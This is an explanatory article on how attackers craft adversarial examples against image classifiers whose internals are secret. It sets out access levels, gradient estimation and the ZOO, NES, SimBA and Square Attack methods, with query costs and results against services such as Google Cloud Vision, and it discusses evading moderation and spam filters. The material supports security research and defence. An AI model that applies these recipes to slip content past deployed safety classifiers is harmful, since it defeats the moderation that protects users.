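# Security of proprietary machine learning models: how attackers search when architecture and parameters are secret

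## What can an outsider observe when a model's internals are secret?

The owner of a proprietary machine learning model keeps its inner workings private and lets others use it only through a service. A customer sends an input, such as a photograph, and gets an output, such as a list of labels. Secrecy protects the owner's investment, but it also affects security, because some people want the model to give wrong answers. A spammer, for example, wants a filter to let an advertisement through. Adversarial machine learning is the study of such attacks and the defences against them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, classifies the attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Secrecy limits the attacker's knowledge, to an extent that depends on what the service still reveals.

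### Scores, parameters and gradients

Much of the research concerns image classifiers. To a computer, an image is a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, which researchers often scale to between 0 and 1. A classifier is a function that turns this list into a score for each class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, write the scores as f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ stands for the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model is in use. The architecture specifies which operations the function performs and in what order, but not the values of the parameters.

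Take an image of only three pixels and a choice between cat and dog. The architecture is a weighted sum plus a constant,

g = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b,

followed by a formula that turns g into a score for cat, 1/(1 + e^(−g)), and gives the remainder to dog. The label is therefore cat whenever g is above zero. Suppose training has arrived at the weights 3, −2 and 0.5 and the constant −0.3. An image with the pixel values (0.5, 0.6, 0.4) then has g = 0.2, which makes the scores 0.55 for cat and 0.45 for dog.

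The gradient is the list of numbers saying how the model's output changes as each part of the input changes. For g it is the list of weights, (3, −2, 0.5). Biggio, Corona and colleagues note in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013, put online in 2017) that the same holds for every linear classifier. Anyone who has this list knows to lower the first pixel, raise the second and lower the third to reduce g. Shifting each by 0.05 brings g down to −0.075, and the label becomes dog. Of the eight ways to shift all three pixels up or down by 0.05, only two change the label.

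For a neural network the gradient takes more work. Biggio and colleagues write it out for a network with one hidden layer, that is, one layer of intermediate units between the pixels and the score s. The entry for pixel i is

s(1 − s) · Σₖ wₖ δₖ(1 − δₖ) vₖᵢ,

where δₖ is the output of the k-th hidden unit, vₖᵢ the weight that leads from the pixel to that unit, and wₖ the weight that leads from the unit to the score. Someone who holds the architecture and the parameters can calculate this exactly. Someone who sees only s cannot, since the formula calls for every weight on the way from the pixel to the score. The result also differs from one image to the next, whereas a linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere.

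### What counts as a successful attack

The altered three-pixel image is an adversarial example, an input changed slightly so that the model gets it wrong. Researchers define "slightly" with a perturbation budget, epsilon (ε), the largest change they allow the attacker to make to the input. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) measures the largest change to any single pixel value and sets ε at 0.05, as in the example above.

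Another measure is total distance, for which one squares all the changes, adds them up and takes the root. The first attack on deep image classifiers, by Szegedy and others in 2013, used this measure without any ceiling. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives it as a minimisation:

minimise ‖x − x′‖² subject to C(x′) = t,

with every pixel value of the new image x′ between 0 and 1. Here C(x′) is the label of the new image and t the wrong label that the attacker wants, so the search is for the nearest image that carries this label.

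A change to an image can be small by one of the two measures and large by the other. InceptionV3, the network Ilyas and colleagues tested their attacks on, takes images of 299 by 299 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 268,203 values in all. Shifting every value by 0.05 just meets the per-pixel limit but gives a total distance of about 26. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives a total distance of only 1 but is 20 times the per-pixel limit.

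A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the wrong output the attacker chose, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong output. Ilyas and colleagues chose a random target class for each test image and counted any other label, right or wrong, as a failure. The untargeted standard can be lenient. In *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022), an attack on Google's image-labelling service succeeded if the top label changed at all. On a service with thousands of labels, some of which overlap, a change from "dog" to "mammal" would count as a success. (Older papers use "targeted" differently. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) use the word for attacks on particular samples or users and call the two kinds of error "specific" and "generic".) When there are only two classes, as in a spam filter, the two kinds of attack are the same because only one wrong answer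 is possible.

### A ladder of access

A white-box attack uses the architecture and parameters of the target model (the proprietary model under attack), while a black-box attack does not. Usage varies, however, and *SoK: Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) counts an attack as white-box even if it uses only a summary of the training data.

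"Black-box" services differ in how much they return for each query, meaning one input sent to the target model and the output that comes back. *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks on image classifiers, classifies attacks first by whether the attacker can send queries and then by how detailed the answers are. Adding full disclosure at the top gives five levels of access.

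With the most access, an outsider can see the model's full architecture and parameters. InceptionV3 allows this because anyone can download the trained network, and Ilyas and colleagues restricted their own access to it to imitate settings where an outsider sees less. A model that a company ships inside a phone app may also become fully visible against the company's wishes, because, as Papernot and colleagues point out, reverse engineering can expose its internals.

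At the next level of access down, the service hides the internals but returns a score for every class. OpenAI's free moderation service, which checks text and images for harmful content, works this way. According to OpenAI's current guide, it returns a number between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories, such as harassment or violence. For an image without text, only six categories work, and the other seven return 0. In 2018, Clarifai's detector for "not safe for work" images gave the same level of access. It returned a single probability, but it had only two classes, so that number also determined the probability of the other class.

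Other services return scores for only the top few classes. In 2018, Google Cloud Vision, the labelling service mentioned above, chose among several thousand classes and returned at most ten. Ilyas and colleagues also report that the number varied between queries, that the scores did not sum to one and that Google published no list of the possible labels. By 2022 the service usually returned ten labels, and outsiders still did not know most of the label set. An attacker who wants a particular label gets no score for it unless it is among those returned. Suya and colleagues consider this level of access the most likely one for a commercial classifier, yet they found only one published attack designed for it.

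At the fourth level of access, an outsider sees only a label or a yes-or-no answer, without scores. As of 2018, Google Photos users could see which labels the service attached to their pictures and in what order. A face-recognition tool that reports only a match or a mismatch reveals even less.

At the lowest level of access, an outsider cannot query the model at all. For example, OpenAI has a separate image classifier for child sexual abuse material that only approved organisations can use. Practical obstacles can also prevent queries. Suya and colleagues give the example of malware that has to get past a scanner on the victim's side, where the malware's author never sees the scanner's verdict.

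The ladder leaves out the number of queries an attacker can make, which varies separately. Attackers generally need more queries on the lower rungs. Clarifai charged for queries after the first 2,500. A company that places an encrypted model on the customer's hardware keeps the parameters hidden but may be unable to limit queries.

Biggio and Roli argue that no attack is truly "zero-knowledge", because anyone who attacks a classifier knows what task it performs. If it sorts pictures of animals, for example, the attacker knows that its inputs are pixels and that its owner trained it on pictures of animals.

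### Parameters, training data and defences

A company that calls its model secret may be referring to the parameters, the training data or the defences around the model. Any of these can be public while the others stay secret, but people often don't distinguish between them.

Papernot and colleagues distinguish secret parameters from secret training data by what is at stake. The parameters may be valuable intellectual property, whereas the training data may be, say, patient records, which need to stay private whatever happens to the model. An attacker with the parameters could compute the exact gradient, while one with the training data, or data much like it, could train a surrogate model, a stand-in for the target that the attacker holds in full. Suya and colleagues therefore treat knowledge of the data as a separate axis, from no overlap with the target's data to complete overlap. A company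 that trains on a public dataset but hides the parameters is at the "complete" end of that axis.

OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), a data sheet for the moderation model, shows what one provider chooses to disclose. It lists the categories and the form of the outputs, and gives an accuracy figure for each category on text, from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content, on a measure where 1 is perfect. It describes the training data only in general terms, as public material from the internet, data from partners, contributions from users and human trainers, and some synthetic examples. It does not include the training data itself or the model's parameters.

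Many defences sit outside the model. OpenAI's guide suggests that developers use the moderation scores to filter content, send a request to a human reviewer or act against an account. Someone using an application built this way sees at most the result, and may not be able to tell whether a filter blocked the content or the model itself refused.

Knowing how a defence works has helped attackers considerably in research. Wiyatno and colleagues report that a new attack broke defensive distillation, once the leading defence against adversarial examples, within a year, and that several defences accepted for a major conference in 2018 were broken shortly after the acceptances were announced. Because these defences were published, other researchers could build adaptive attacks, which are redesigned using knowledge of the defence. A company that keeps its defences secret withholds that knowledge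 from attackers, but the secrecy is not evidence that its defences are stronger than published ones.

### From spam filters to neural networks

Attacks of this kind began with email. Biggio and Roli date the field to 2004, ten years before the work on deep networks that made it widely known. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described spam filtering as a game between a filter that adds up the evidence from each word and a spammer who is penalized for every word changed. The spammer knows the filter completely, including its parameters, and so does not need to query it.

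Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called that assumption unrealistic and gave the spammer a test account behind the filter. The spammer queries the filter by sending a message to the account and checking whether it arrives. The spammer starts with a legitimate email that gets through and makes it more like the spam one word at a time, keeping each change that the filter still lets through. The spammer also tries replacing two of the remaining differences with a single one. Lowd and Meek proved that the final email differs from the spam by at most twice the minimum number of words needed to get past the filter.

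They then tried the procedure on two types of filter they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The median number of queries ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the word list, and over half of the disguised messages were within 17% of the optimum. These figures exclude the 16% of runs for one filter and 28% for the other that could not start because swapping words in the email body never changed the filter's classification.

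*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the result beyond linear filters. Its proofs cover any classifier for which either the blocked messages or the permitted ones form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between two points of the region never leaves it. Reconstructing the boundary of such a region can take exponentially many queries in the number of features. Finding a message that evades the filter with close to the smallest possible change takes only polynomially many, at least when change is measured as a weighted sum across features. An attacker can therefore get spam through without learning the whole boundary. The proofs rely on strong assumptions, including that the attacker knows the features, can send any query and faces a filter that does not change during the attack.

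When research turned to neural networks, it again assumed attackers with full knowledge. Biggio and colleagues used the gradient to get malicious PDF files past support vector machines (an older type of classifier) and small neural networks, though they also considered an attacker who has only a surrogate model. Szegedy and others used the gradient to fool deep image classifiers. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) summarises their results, noting that the human eye could not tell some of the altered images from the originals and that the same altered image often fooled other networks with a different architecture or different training data. But making the images required the gradient, which a service supplies only at the highest level of access.

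## Why does hiding the internals make a targeted attack harder?

An attacker who can compute the gradient knows at once whether to raise or lower each pixel value. When the model's internals are hidden, the attacker has to work this out from the answers to queries.

### What one backward pass provides

A neural network computes its scores in a forward pass, layer by layer from the pixels to the output. A single backward pass goes through the same layers in reverse and gives the gradient entries for all pixel values together. In a network with one hidden layer, for instance, the factor s(1 − s)wₖδₖ(1 − δₖ) is the same for every pixel, so the computer calculates it once per hidden unit and reuses it for the whole image. Nesterov (2011) notes in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions* that computing a whole gradient takes at most four times as much work as computing the function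 itself.

A simple attack then needs only the signs of the entries. Bhagoji, He and colleagues, in *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms*, write it as

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ℓ(x)),

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss ℓ, a number that measures how badly the model does on the image. Every pixel value moves by the full perturbation budget in the direction that makes the model do worse. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces the loss with the target class's lead over the other classes. On a two-class linear classifier, no other change within the per-pixel limit works better. The gradient of a deep network shifts as the image changes, so attackers usually take several smaller steps and compute a new gradient after each one. According to Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, a few steps are often enough.

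### The handicap on a linear classifier

A linear classifier shows how much an attacker loses without the gradient. Write the weighted sum from the cat-and-dog example as g = w · x + b, now with d input values instead of three. Call the value of g at the starting image the margin, m. Adding a change r to the image alters g by

w · r = ‖w‖ ‖r‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between r and w. The label flips once this reaches −m. Since a cosine cannot go below −1, the shortest successful change points exactly against w and has length m/‖w‖. In the three-pixel example with the weights 3, −2 and 0.5, ‖w‖ is 3.64 and the margin is 0.2, so the shortest change has length 0.055.

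An attacker who does not know w can pick a random direction and try moving both ways along it. The change must then have length m/(‖w‖ |cos θ|), where θ is the angle between that direction and w. If we rotate the axes so that the first lies along w, cos θ is the first coordinate of a random unit vector. The squares of the vector's d coordinates add up to 1 and, by symmetry, have the same average, so each averages 1/d. The size of cos θ is therefore typically about 1/√d, and the random direction needs a change about √d times as long as the shortest one.

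InceptionV3's images have 268,203 values, so √d is about 518. If the shortest successful change has length 1, a change in a random direction typically has to be about 518 long to succeed, which is the distance between an all-black image and an all-white one. In half of all directions, the change would have to be longer than about 770, which is more than the distance between any two images.

The per-pixel limit gives the same factor. If all the weights have the same size a, shifting every value by 0.05 in the right direction changes g by 0.05 × 268,203 × a, or about 13,410a. If the attacker chooses up or down at random for each value, most of the shifts cancel and g typically changes by only about 26a.

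In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved that the factor of √d holds, up to constants and with high probability, for linear classifiers with any number of classes. Deep networks have curved boundaries between classes, so the proof applies to them only if the boundary is nearly flat on the scale of the attack. They could not measure the curvature directly in so many dimensions, so they drew two-dimensional slices through the boundaries of three classifiers. The boundaries looked almost flat except where several classes met. Judging by one of these slices, the boundary was flat enough for the proof to cover an attacker who can combine about d/1,000 random directions. The proof requires a much flatter boundary for a single random direction, so the factor of 518 is an extrapolation for deep networks.

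### The price of one gradient

An attacker can avoid guessing by measuring the gradient. To measure the entry for pixel value i, the attacker raises that value by a small amount δ, lowers it by the same amount and compares the two results:

[g(x + δeᵢ) − g(x − δeᵢ)] / 2δ,

where eᵢ stands for a change to that value alone. This takes two queries per value, or 2d in total. For a 299 by 299 colour image, as Ilyas and colleagues calculate, one gradient costs 536,406 queries. Measuring only upwards from the original image would take 268,204 but give a less accurate result. Smaller images are much cheaper, as the following figures for two common research datasets (MNIST, of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, of small photographs) and for InceptionV3 show.

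| Input | Values (d) | √d | Queries for one gradient (2d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit, 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 28 | 1,568 |
| CIFAR-10 photograph, 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 55 | 6,144 |
| InceptionV3 image, 299 × 299, colour | 268,203 | 518 | 536,406 |

Estimating the gradient at a single point takes about 540,000 queries. At the price Clarifai charged in 2018, at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries, that comes to nearly $1,300. An attack of ten steps needs ten gradients, or about 5.4 million queries.

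The accuracy of the measurements also depends on how precisely the service reports its scores. In the cat-and-dog example, the attacker can compute g as the logarithm of the ratio of the two scores. With exact scores and δ = 0.01, six queries recover the weights almost perfectly. If the service rounds its scores to two decimals, the same six queries give roughly 4, −2 and 0 instead of 3, −2 and 0.5. The third pixel seems to have no effect because the scores from both of its queries round to 0.55. A larger δ makes the differences easier to see, but it also makes the estimate less accurate on a curved function.

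### Optimisation without gradients

Testing one value at a time is not the only way to proceed. Nesterov analysed a method that picks a random direction u at each step, compares the function at x and at x + μu for some small μ, and moves to

x − h · [f(x + μu) − f(x)]/μ · u,

where h sets the length of the step. The search moves forward along u if the function falls that way and backward if it rises. Averaged over all directions, the step follows the gradient. Any single step goes mostly sideways, however, because a random direction is nearly at right angles to the gradient, and the average squared length of the estimate can be d + 4 times that of the true gradient. The method therefore has to take much shorter steps. In the journal version of the paper, Nesterov and Spokoiny (2017) put the cost at no more than about d times as many steps as a gradient method usually needs. In one of Nesterov's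 tests on a simple quadratic function, the gradient method took 1,034 steps to reach a given accuracy and the random method about 4,190 × d. He suggests that the extra factor of four comes from his cautious choice of step length.

With gradients, the error after k steps shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. With two function values per step, it shrinks in proportion to √(d/k), where d is the number of variables, so reaching the same accuracy takes d times as many steps. Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013) showed in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* that no method using two function values per step can do much better in the worst case. Their lower bound applies to algorithms that see noisy function values, with the same noise in both values of a pair. An algorithm can match a gradient method's number of steps, but only by making about d queries in each step.

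Both results assume that the function is convex, like a bowl with a single lowest region, but a neural network's score is not a convex function of the pixels. For smooth non-convex functions, Nesterov proved only that the search reaches a point where the gradient is close to zero, in a number of steps proportional to d. An image at such a point may still have its original label. If the function can have kinks, his bound grows with the cube of d. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) uses a bound of this type to argue that its defence forces attackers to take more steps. But an upper bound only shows how many steps are enough, so raising it does not prove that an attack needs more. An attacker can also stop as soon as the label changes, without reaching the lowest point.

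In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) looked for the minimum number of queries that the attack itself needs. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the task, the training method and the distribution of the data, but not the training set. Each query returns one of two labels. The attacker has to use these labels to produce a rule for changing images that fools the classifier at least half as often as the best white-box attack would.

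The proof counts the rules an attacker could end up with. There are at most 2^q sequences of q yes-or-no answers, so there are at most 2^q such rules. If each rule works on no more than a fraction p of the classifiers that training might have produced, q has to be at least about log₂(1/p). When p is one in a million, this lower bound is only about 20 queries. The bound is large only when training could have produced an enormous variety of boundaries.

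The amount of variety depends on the type of classifier. Głuch and Urbanke consider points on two parallel lines, one per class. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, has a jagged boundary, and attacking it takes a number of queries proportional to the size of the training set. If the classifier is a straight line, the attacker can locate it with two binary searches, regardless of the training set's size. For a simple neural network that separates two concentric spheres, they argue that an attack needs a number of queries proportional to d. They proved this only for a simplified version of the network's errors and conjecture that the real network is at least as hard to attack. None of these results gives a minimum number of queries for a commercial image classifier.

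### Why a chosen label is harder to reach

A targeted attack on a model with many classes is also harder because the target class must score higher than all the others, while an untargeted attack needs only one class, whichever it is, to score higher than the current one. Ilyas and colleagues call the targeted attack strictly harder, since every targeted success is also an untargeted one.

A target class can be much farther away than the nearest wrong class. In a linear classifier, the distance to the point where another class ties with the current one is the gap between their scores divided by the length of the difference between their weight vectors. Suppose an image is classified as cat, with a score 0.2 above dog and 3 above truck, and both weight differences have length 2. Dog is then 0.1 away, while truck is at least 1.5 away, and farther if another class lies between them. An attacker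 who moves in a random direction must go about √d times as far to reach truck, where d is the number of input dimensions, and will probably enter another class or reach the limit on how far the input can change first.

In one example, Fawzi and colleagues altered a picture of a cauliflower with random noise, with the best combination of ten random directions, and with the smallest change they could find that altered the label. The network labelled all three results "artichoke". All three would work for an attacker who wanted any wrong label, but not for one who wanted "pineapple".

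A search also needs some sign that it is getting closer. A white-box attacker can compute the gradient of the target class's score no matter how low that score is. A black-box attacker can do nearly as well if the service returns exact scores for all classes, because, as Bhagoji and colleagues point out, taking logarithms recovers the differences between the network's raw scores. If the service rounds to two decimals, a target class with a score below 0.005 shows up as zero and stays at zero after small changes to the image. If the service lists only the top ten classes, the target class is usually missing. If it returns a single label, the attacker learns nothing about the target class until it becomes the top prediction.

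Ilyas and colleagues got around this by starting with an image from the target class and gradually making it look like the original image. The target class then appears in the model's output from the first query, and the attacker has to keep it there as the image changes. Attackers who prepare their images on other models cannot rely on this feedback, and an image designed to get a specific label is less likely to work on the target model than one designed to get any wrong label.

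### Why a rough direction is enough

All of these obstacles raise the number of queries, but every answer still carries some information. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and a label from a list of 1,000 at most about ten. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, relate the number of queries to the bits that each answer reveals about what the attacker wants to know. Their formula is

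N ≈ log₂(1/p) / I,

where p is the acceptable chance of failure and I the number of bits per answer. For a 1% chance of failure, answers that reveal 0.01 bits each call for about 660 queries, and answers that reveal 0.1 bits for about 66. Kaneko and Baldwin present this as a strict minimum, which it cannot be in general, because a single answer that gives the secret away settles the matter at any level of certainty. It is more plausible as an approximation when each answer reveals little.

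The experiments on seven language models fit the approximation well. Attacks that used each answer to choose the next query needed about a thousand queries when the attacker saw only the model's text, about a hundred when the attacker also saw its probabilities, and a few dozen when the attacker saw its full reasoning. Attacks that ignored the answers did not benefit in this way.

An attacker can also fool an image classifier with a rough estimate of the gradient, made by measuring the slope along k random directions and combining the results. On a linear classifier with d input values, the shortest successful change within these directions is about √(d/k) times as long as the shortest one overall. For a 299 by 299 colour image, this factor is 518 with a single random direction but only 10 when k is 1% of d. That takes 2,682 directions and, at two queries each, 5,364 queries, compared with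 536,406 for the full gradient. Fawzi and colleagues tested this rule on four combinations of network and dataset, with 1,000 images for each and k between d/100 and d/4. On average, the change needed was within 10% of the prediction. They add that a change ten times the minimum may still be too small to notice in a complex image.

Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry tested how many of the gradient's signs have to be right. They gave the attack the correct sign for a random 20% of the pixel values, chose the other signs at random and took a single step with ε = 0.05. This made InceptionV3 mislabel more than 60% of 1,000 images. In the example with equal weights, such a step changes g by about 2,680a, which is a fifth of the full effect but about 100 times the effect of random signs. The attack was untargeted, and the experiment supplied the correct signs, so it shows how rough the direction can be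 but not how hard such a direction is to find.

The same paper found two regularities that reduce the number of measurements an attacker needs. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar entries in the gradient, so an attacker can measure them as a group. The gradient also changes little from one step to the next, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 between successive gradients, so the attacker can reuse most of what they learned at the previous step.

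## How does an attacker search when the service returns scores?

Suppose a service returns a score for every class, and an attacker wants it to label a photograph of skiers "dog". The score for dog may start out tiny, but it moves a little whenever the image changes, so the attacker can see whether a change helped. Some attacks use these changes in score to estimate the gradient and then proceed much as a white-box attack would. Others make random changes to the image and keep the ones that raise the score, without estimating the gradient.

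### Measuring one pixel value at a time

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, took a strong white-box attack by Carlini and Wagner and replaced the parts that need the model's internals. Their version looks for an image x that minimises

‖x − x₀‖² + c · f(x, t),

where x₀ is the original image, t is the target class, and c sets how much success counts compared with a small change. The function f measures how far the target class is behind:

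f(x, t) = max{ log F_rival(x) − log F_t(x), 0 }.

Here F_t is the score of the target class and F_rival is the highest score of any other class, so f reaches zero once the two are equal. Carlini and Wagner had used the network's raw scores, which a service does not show. Chen and colleagues found that the logarithms were essential, because a trained network often gives almost all of the score to one class.

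ZOO measures slopes with the two-query difference described above, but only for 128 pixel values at a time instead of the full gradient. It picks the values at random, measures their slopes with 256 queries, adjusts the values and then picks another 128.

On small images, ZOO worked nearly as well as the white-box attack. In about 900 targeted attacks on each dataset, it succeeded 98.9% of the time on MNIST and 96.8% on CIFAR-10, and it changed the images by the same amount as the white-box attack or slightly more. For InceptionV3, which sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes, Chen and colleagues report a single targeted attack. They chose a photograph of a bagel on which their untargeted attack had failed, and tried to get it classified as a grand piano, a class that started with a score of 0.0006%. The search first succeeded after 15,227 rounds, or about 3.9 million queries.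 By then the score for bagel had dropped from 97% to about 0.6%, and the score for grand piano was just above that.

*GenAttack* (Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) later reported a test of ZOO on 100 ImageNet photographs with random target classes, which gives a better estimate of its success rate than a single image can. ZOO reached the target class for 18 of them, with a median of 2.6 million queries per success.

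### Measuring random directions

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, whose 2018 paper is the source of the 0.05 budget in the earlier examples, changed all the pixel values at once. They used a method called natural evolution strategies (NES). Let F(x) be the target class's score for an image x, and let u be a random noise pattern with an independent, normally distributed entry for every pixel value. NES searches for changes to x that raise the average of F over noisy copies x + σu, where σ is a small number, rather than F(x) itself.

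The advantage of the average is that its gradient contains no derivative of F. Moving x shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and for normally distributed noise the effect of the shift is to weight each copy by u/σ. The gradient of the average is therefore

(1/σ) · E[F(x + σu) · u],

where E stands for the average over noise patterns. An attacker can estimate this by drawing some patterns, querying the noisy copies and adding up the patterns, each weighted by the score it produced.

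Used like that, the estimate would be very poor. If F(x) is 0.3 and the noise shifts it by about 0.001, all the patterns get nearly the same weight. So Ilyas and colleagues use every pattern twice, once added and once subtracted, which gives the estimate

G = (1/2nσ) · Σᵢ [F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ

for n mirrored pairs. The constant 0.3 cancels and only the differences remain. Each bracket, divided by 2σ, is the slope of F along one random direction. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, an early version of the work, point out that NES is in this sense the same kind of measurement as ZOO's, made along random directions instead of along the pixel axes.

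The attacker then takes a step and makes sure that the result stays within the perturbation budget:

x_new = clip(x + η · sign(G)).

Each step moves every pixel value up or down by η, and "clip" keeps the result within ε of that pixel's value in the original image. Ilyas and colleagues set η to 0.01, σ to 0.001 and n to 25, so one step takes 50 queries. They also add momentum, so each step combines the new estimate with earlier ones.

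### Why such a poor estimate works

Twenty-five random patterns cover 25 of 268,203 directions. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is about √(25/268,203), or 0.01, so the angle is about 89.4 degrees. An estimate this close to a right angle may still be useful.

In the earlier example of a linear classifier whose weights all have the same size a, an estimate with a cosine of 0.01 has the right sign for about 50.4% of the pixel values. There are so many values that about 2,070 more of them move the right way than the wrong way, so a step of 0.01 raises the weighted sum by about 21a. Perfect signs would raise it by 2,682a, while random signs would change it by about 5a, lowering it as often as raising it.

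At 50 queries per step, the median attack by Ilyas and colleagues took about 230 steps. The errors in different steps are unrelated and largely cancel, while the correct parts point the same way and add up. If the gradient stayed the same, 230 estimates would amount to measurements along 5,750 random directions, and their average would have a cosine of about 0.15 with the true gradient. On a linear classifier, a change in that direction would have to be about seven times as long as the shortest change that succeeds, which can still be too small to notice. The actual search does less well because it moves after every estimate, clipping undoes some of the progress, and the gradient drifts slowly as the image changes.

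NES needs far fewer queries than ZOO because it provides a slightly better than even guess about which way to move every pixel value, so the attacker can move them all. Its individual estimates are no better than ZOO's. With 50 queries, ZOO's method would measure 25 values exactly and learn nothing about the others, which on average also gives a cosine of about 0.01. But the attacker could then move only those 25 values with any confidence, and shifting each by the full 0.05 would raise the weighted sum by just 1.25a.

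This advantage depends on the per-pixel limit. If the attacker must instead keep the total distance small, as ZOO tries to do, NES has no such advantage against a linear classifier. Partly for this reason, Ilyas and colleagues did not compare directly with ZOO, although they estimated the saving at two to three orders of magnitude.

### Results with full and partial scores

For their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues drew 1,000 ImageNet test images and gave each a random target class. The budget was 0.05, the settings were the same for every image, and a search that had not succeeded after one million queries counted as a failure. When InceptionV3 returned all 1,000 scores, the attack succeeded on 99.2% of the images with a median of 11,550 queries. When it returned only the top class and the score of that class, the attack succeeded on 93.6% with a median of 49,624. (An earlier version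 of the paper gives 11,650 queries and 93.7%.)

Some searches took many more queries than the median. With full scores, the 2017 version had the same success rate and needed a mean of 24,780 queries. When the service returned only the top ten scores, the mean was 104,342. In both versions, cutting the list of scores meant the attack needed about four times as many queries.

The altered image may also have to work from different angles, because an attacker who prints it can't control the angle at which a camera sees it. In the 2017 version, Ilyas and colleagues therefore looked for images that keep the false label when rotated by up to 30 degrees either way. They raised the average target score over random rotations instead of the score of one fixed image, and doubled the budget to 0.1. Across ten images, the attack took a mean of 3.78 million queries per image, and the resulting images received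 the target label in 95.7% of random rotations.

### Starting from an image of the target class

When the service returns only partial scores, Ilyas and colleagues start with a real photograph of the target class and gradually change it until it looks like the original image.

The attacker first allows each pixel value to differ from the original image by up to 0.5. Clipping the dog photograph to this range leaves much of the dog visible, so the service still returns "dog". The attacker then repeatedly takes an NES step to raise the score for "dog", lowers the limit slightly, say from 0.5 to 0.499, and clips the image again, which pulls it towards the skiers. If "dog" drops off the list, the attacker tries a shorter step. If that also fails, the attacker goes back to the previous image and lowers the limit more slowly from then on. The search ends when the limit reaches the perturbation budget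 and "dog" is still the top label.

When the list contains only one class, "dog" has to stay in first place throughout the search, which helps explain why the attack needs more queries and fails more often. The same idea works without any scores, but it takes many more queries.

Ilyas and colleagues then tried the method on Google Cloud Vision. The search needs only a number that goes up when the image becomes more dog-like, so it works even though the service doesn't publish its label list and returns irregular scores. Starting from a photograph of a dog and using a budget of 0.1, they produced a picture of skiers that the service labelled "dog" with a score of 91%. Two correct labels, "snow" (84%) and "winter" (67%), remained on the list below it.

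It was the first targeted attack on the service, but it covered only one pair of images and used twice the budget of the main experiment. The paper does not give the number of queries. The 2017 version also describes an untargeted attack on a picture of a rifle. The search lowered the highest score among all gun-like labels, so that replacing one gun-like label with another would not count as a success.

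### Trying changes and keeping the good ones

Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, reasoned that if the boundary between two classes is close, an attacker need not be careful about the direction. Their method, SimBA, fits into fewer than 20 lines of code. It works through a list of directions in random order. For each direction q it does the following:

1. Query the image with εq added. (In this method ε is the length of one step, not the overall budget.) If the target class's score rises, keep the change.
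2. Otherwise query the image with εq subtracted, and keep that change if the score rises.
3. If neither helps, leave the image alone and go on to the next direction.

The search takes about one and a half queries per direction. In the simplest version, each direction is one colour value of one pixel. The directions are at right angles to one another and none is repeated, so the total distance after T steps of size ε is at most ε√T. With the step of 0.2 that Guo and colleagues used, 400 accepted changes add up to a distance of 4. An attacker who wants a smaller change can take shorter steps but will need more of them.

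On 1,000 ImageNet images with random target classes, SimBA succeeded every time against ResNet-50, another widely used network, with a median of 7,038 queries. That is fewer than NES needed, but the two attacks had different limits on how they could change an image. SimBA keeps the total distance from the original small, while the NES experiment limited the change to each pixel. A single change of 0.2 in SimBA is four times that per-pixel limit.

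Guo and colleagues also tested SimBA on Google Cloud Vision, using 50 images. They counted an attack as successful if it removed the top three labels, whatever replaced them, and about 70% of the attacks succeeded within 5,000 queries. In one case, the service's label for a picture changed from camera equipment to gun, though the attack had not targeted that label. The 70% is therefore a success rate for untargeted attacks only.

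Square Attack, by Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, makes larger changes and uses the whole budget from the beginning. The first image has vertical stripes one pixel wide. Within a stripe, each of the three colours is either raised by ε or lowered by ε, at random. After that, each round consists of one query:

1. Choose a square at a random position.
2. For each colour, choose +ε or −ε at random and apply it to the whole square, replacing the change that was there before.
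3. Query the new image and keep it only if the target class's score has risen.

The squares shrink as the search goes on. In the targeted experiments they started at 1% of the image, which is about 30 by 30 pixels for InceptionV3. Throughout the search, almost every pixel value sits at one end of its permitted range, so the attacker only has to find which end to use.

For untargeted attacks, Andriushchenko and colleagues compare the correct class's score with the highest score among the other classes, much as ZOO's function f does. In targeted attacks, they found that the same kind of comparison wasted queries and that raising the target class's own score worked better. They suspect the comparison does poorly because the highest-scoring other class keeps changing, so a square chosen to beat one class undoes progress against another.

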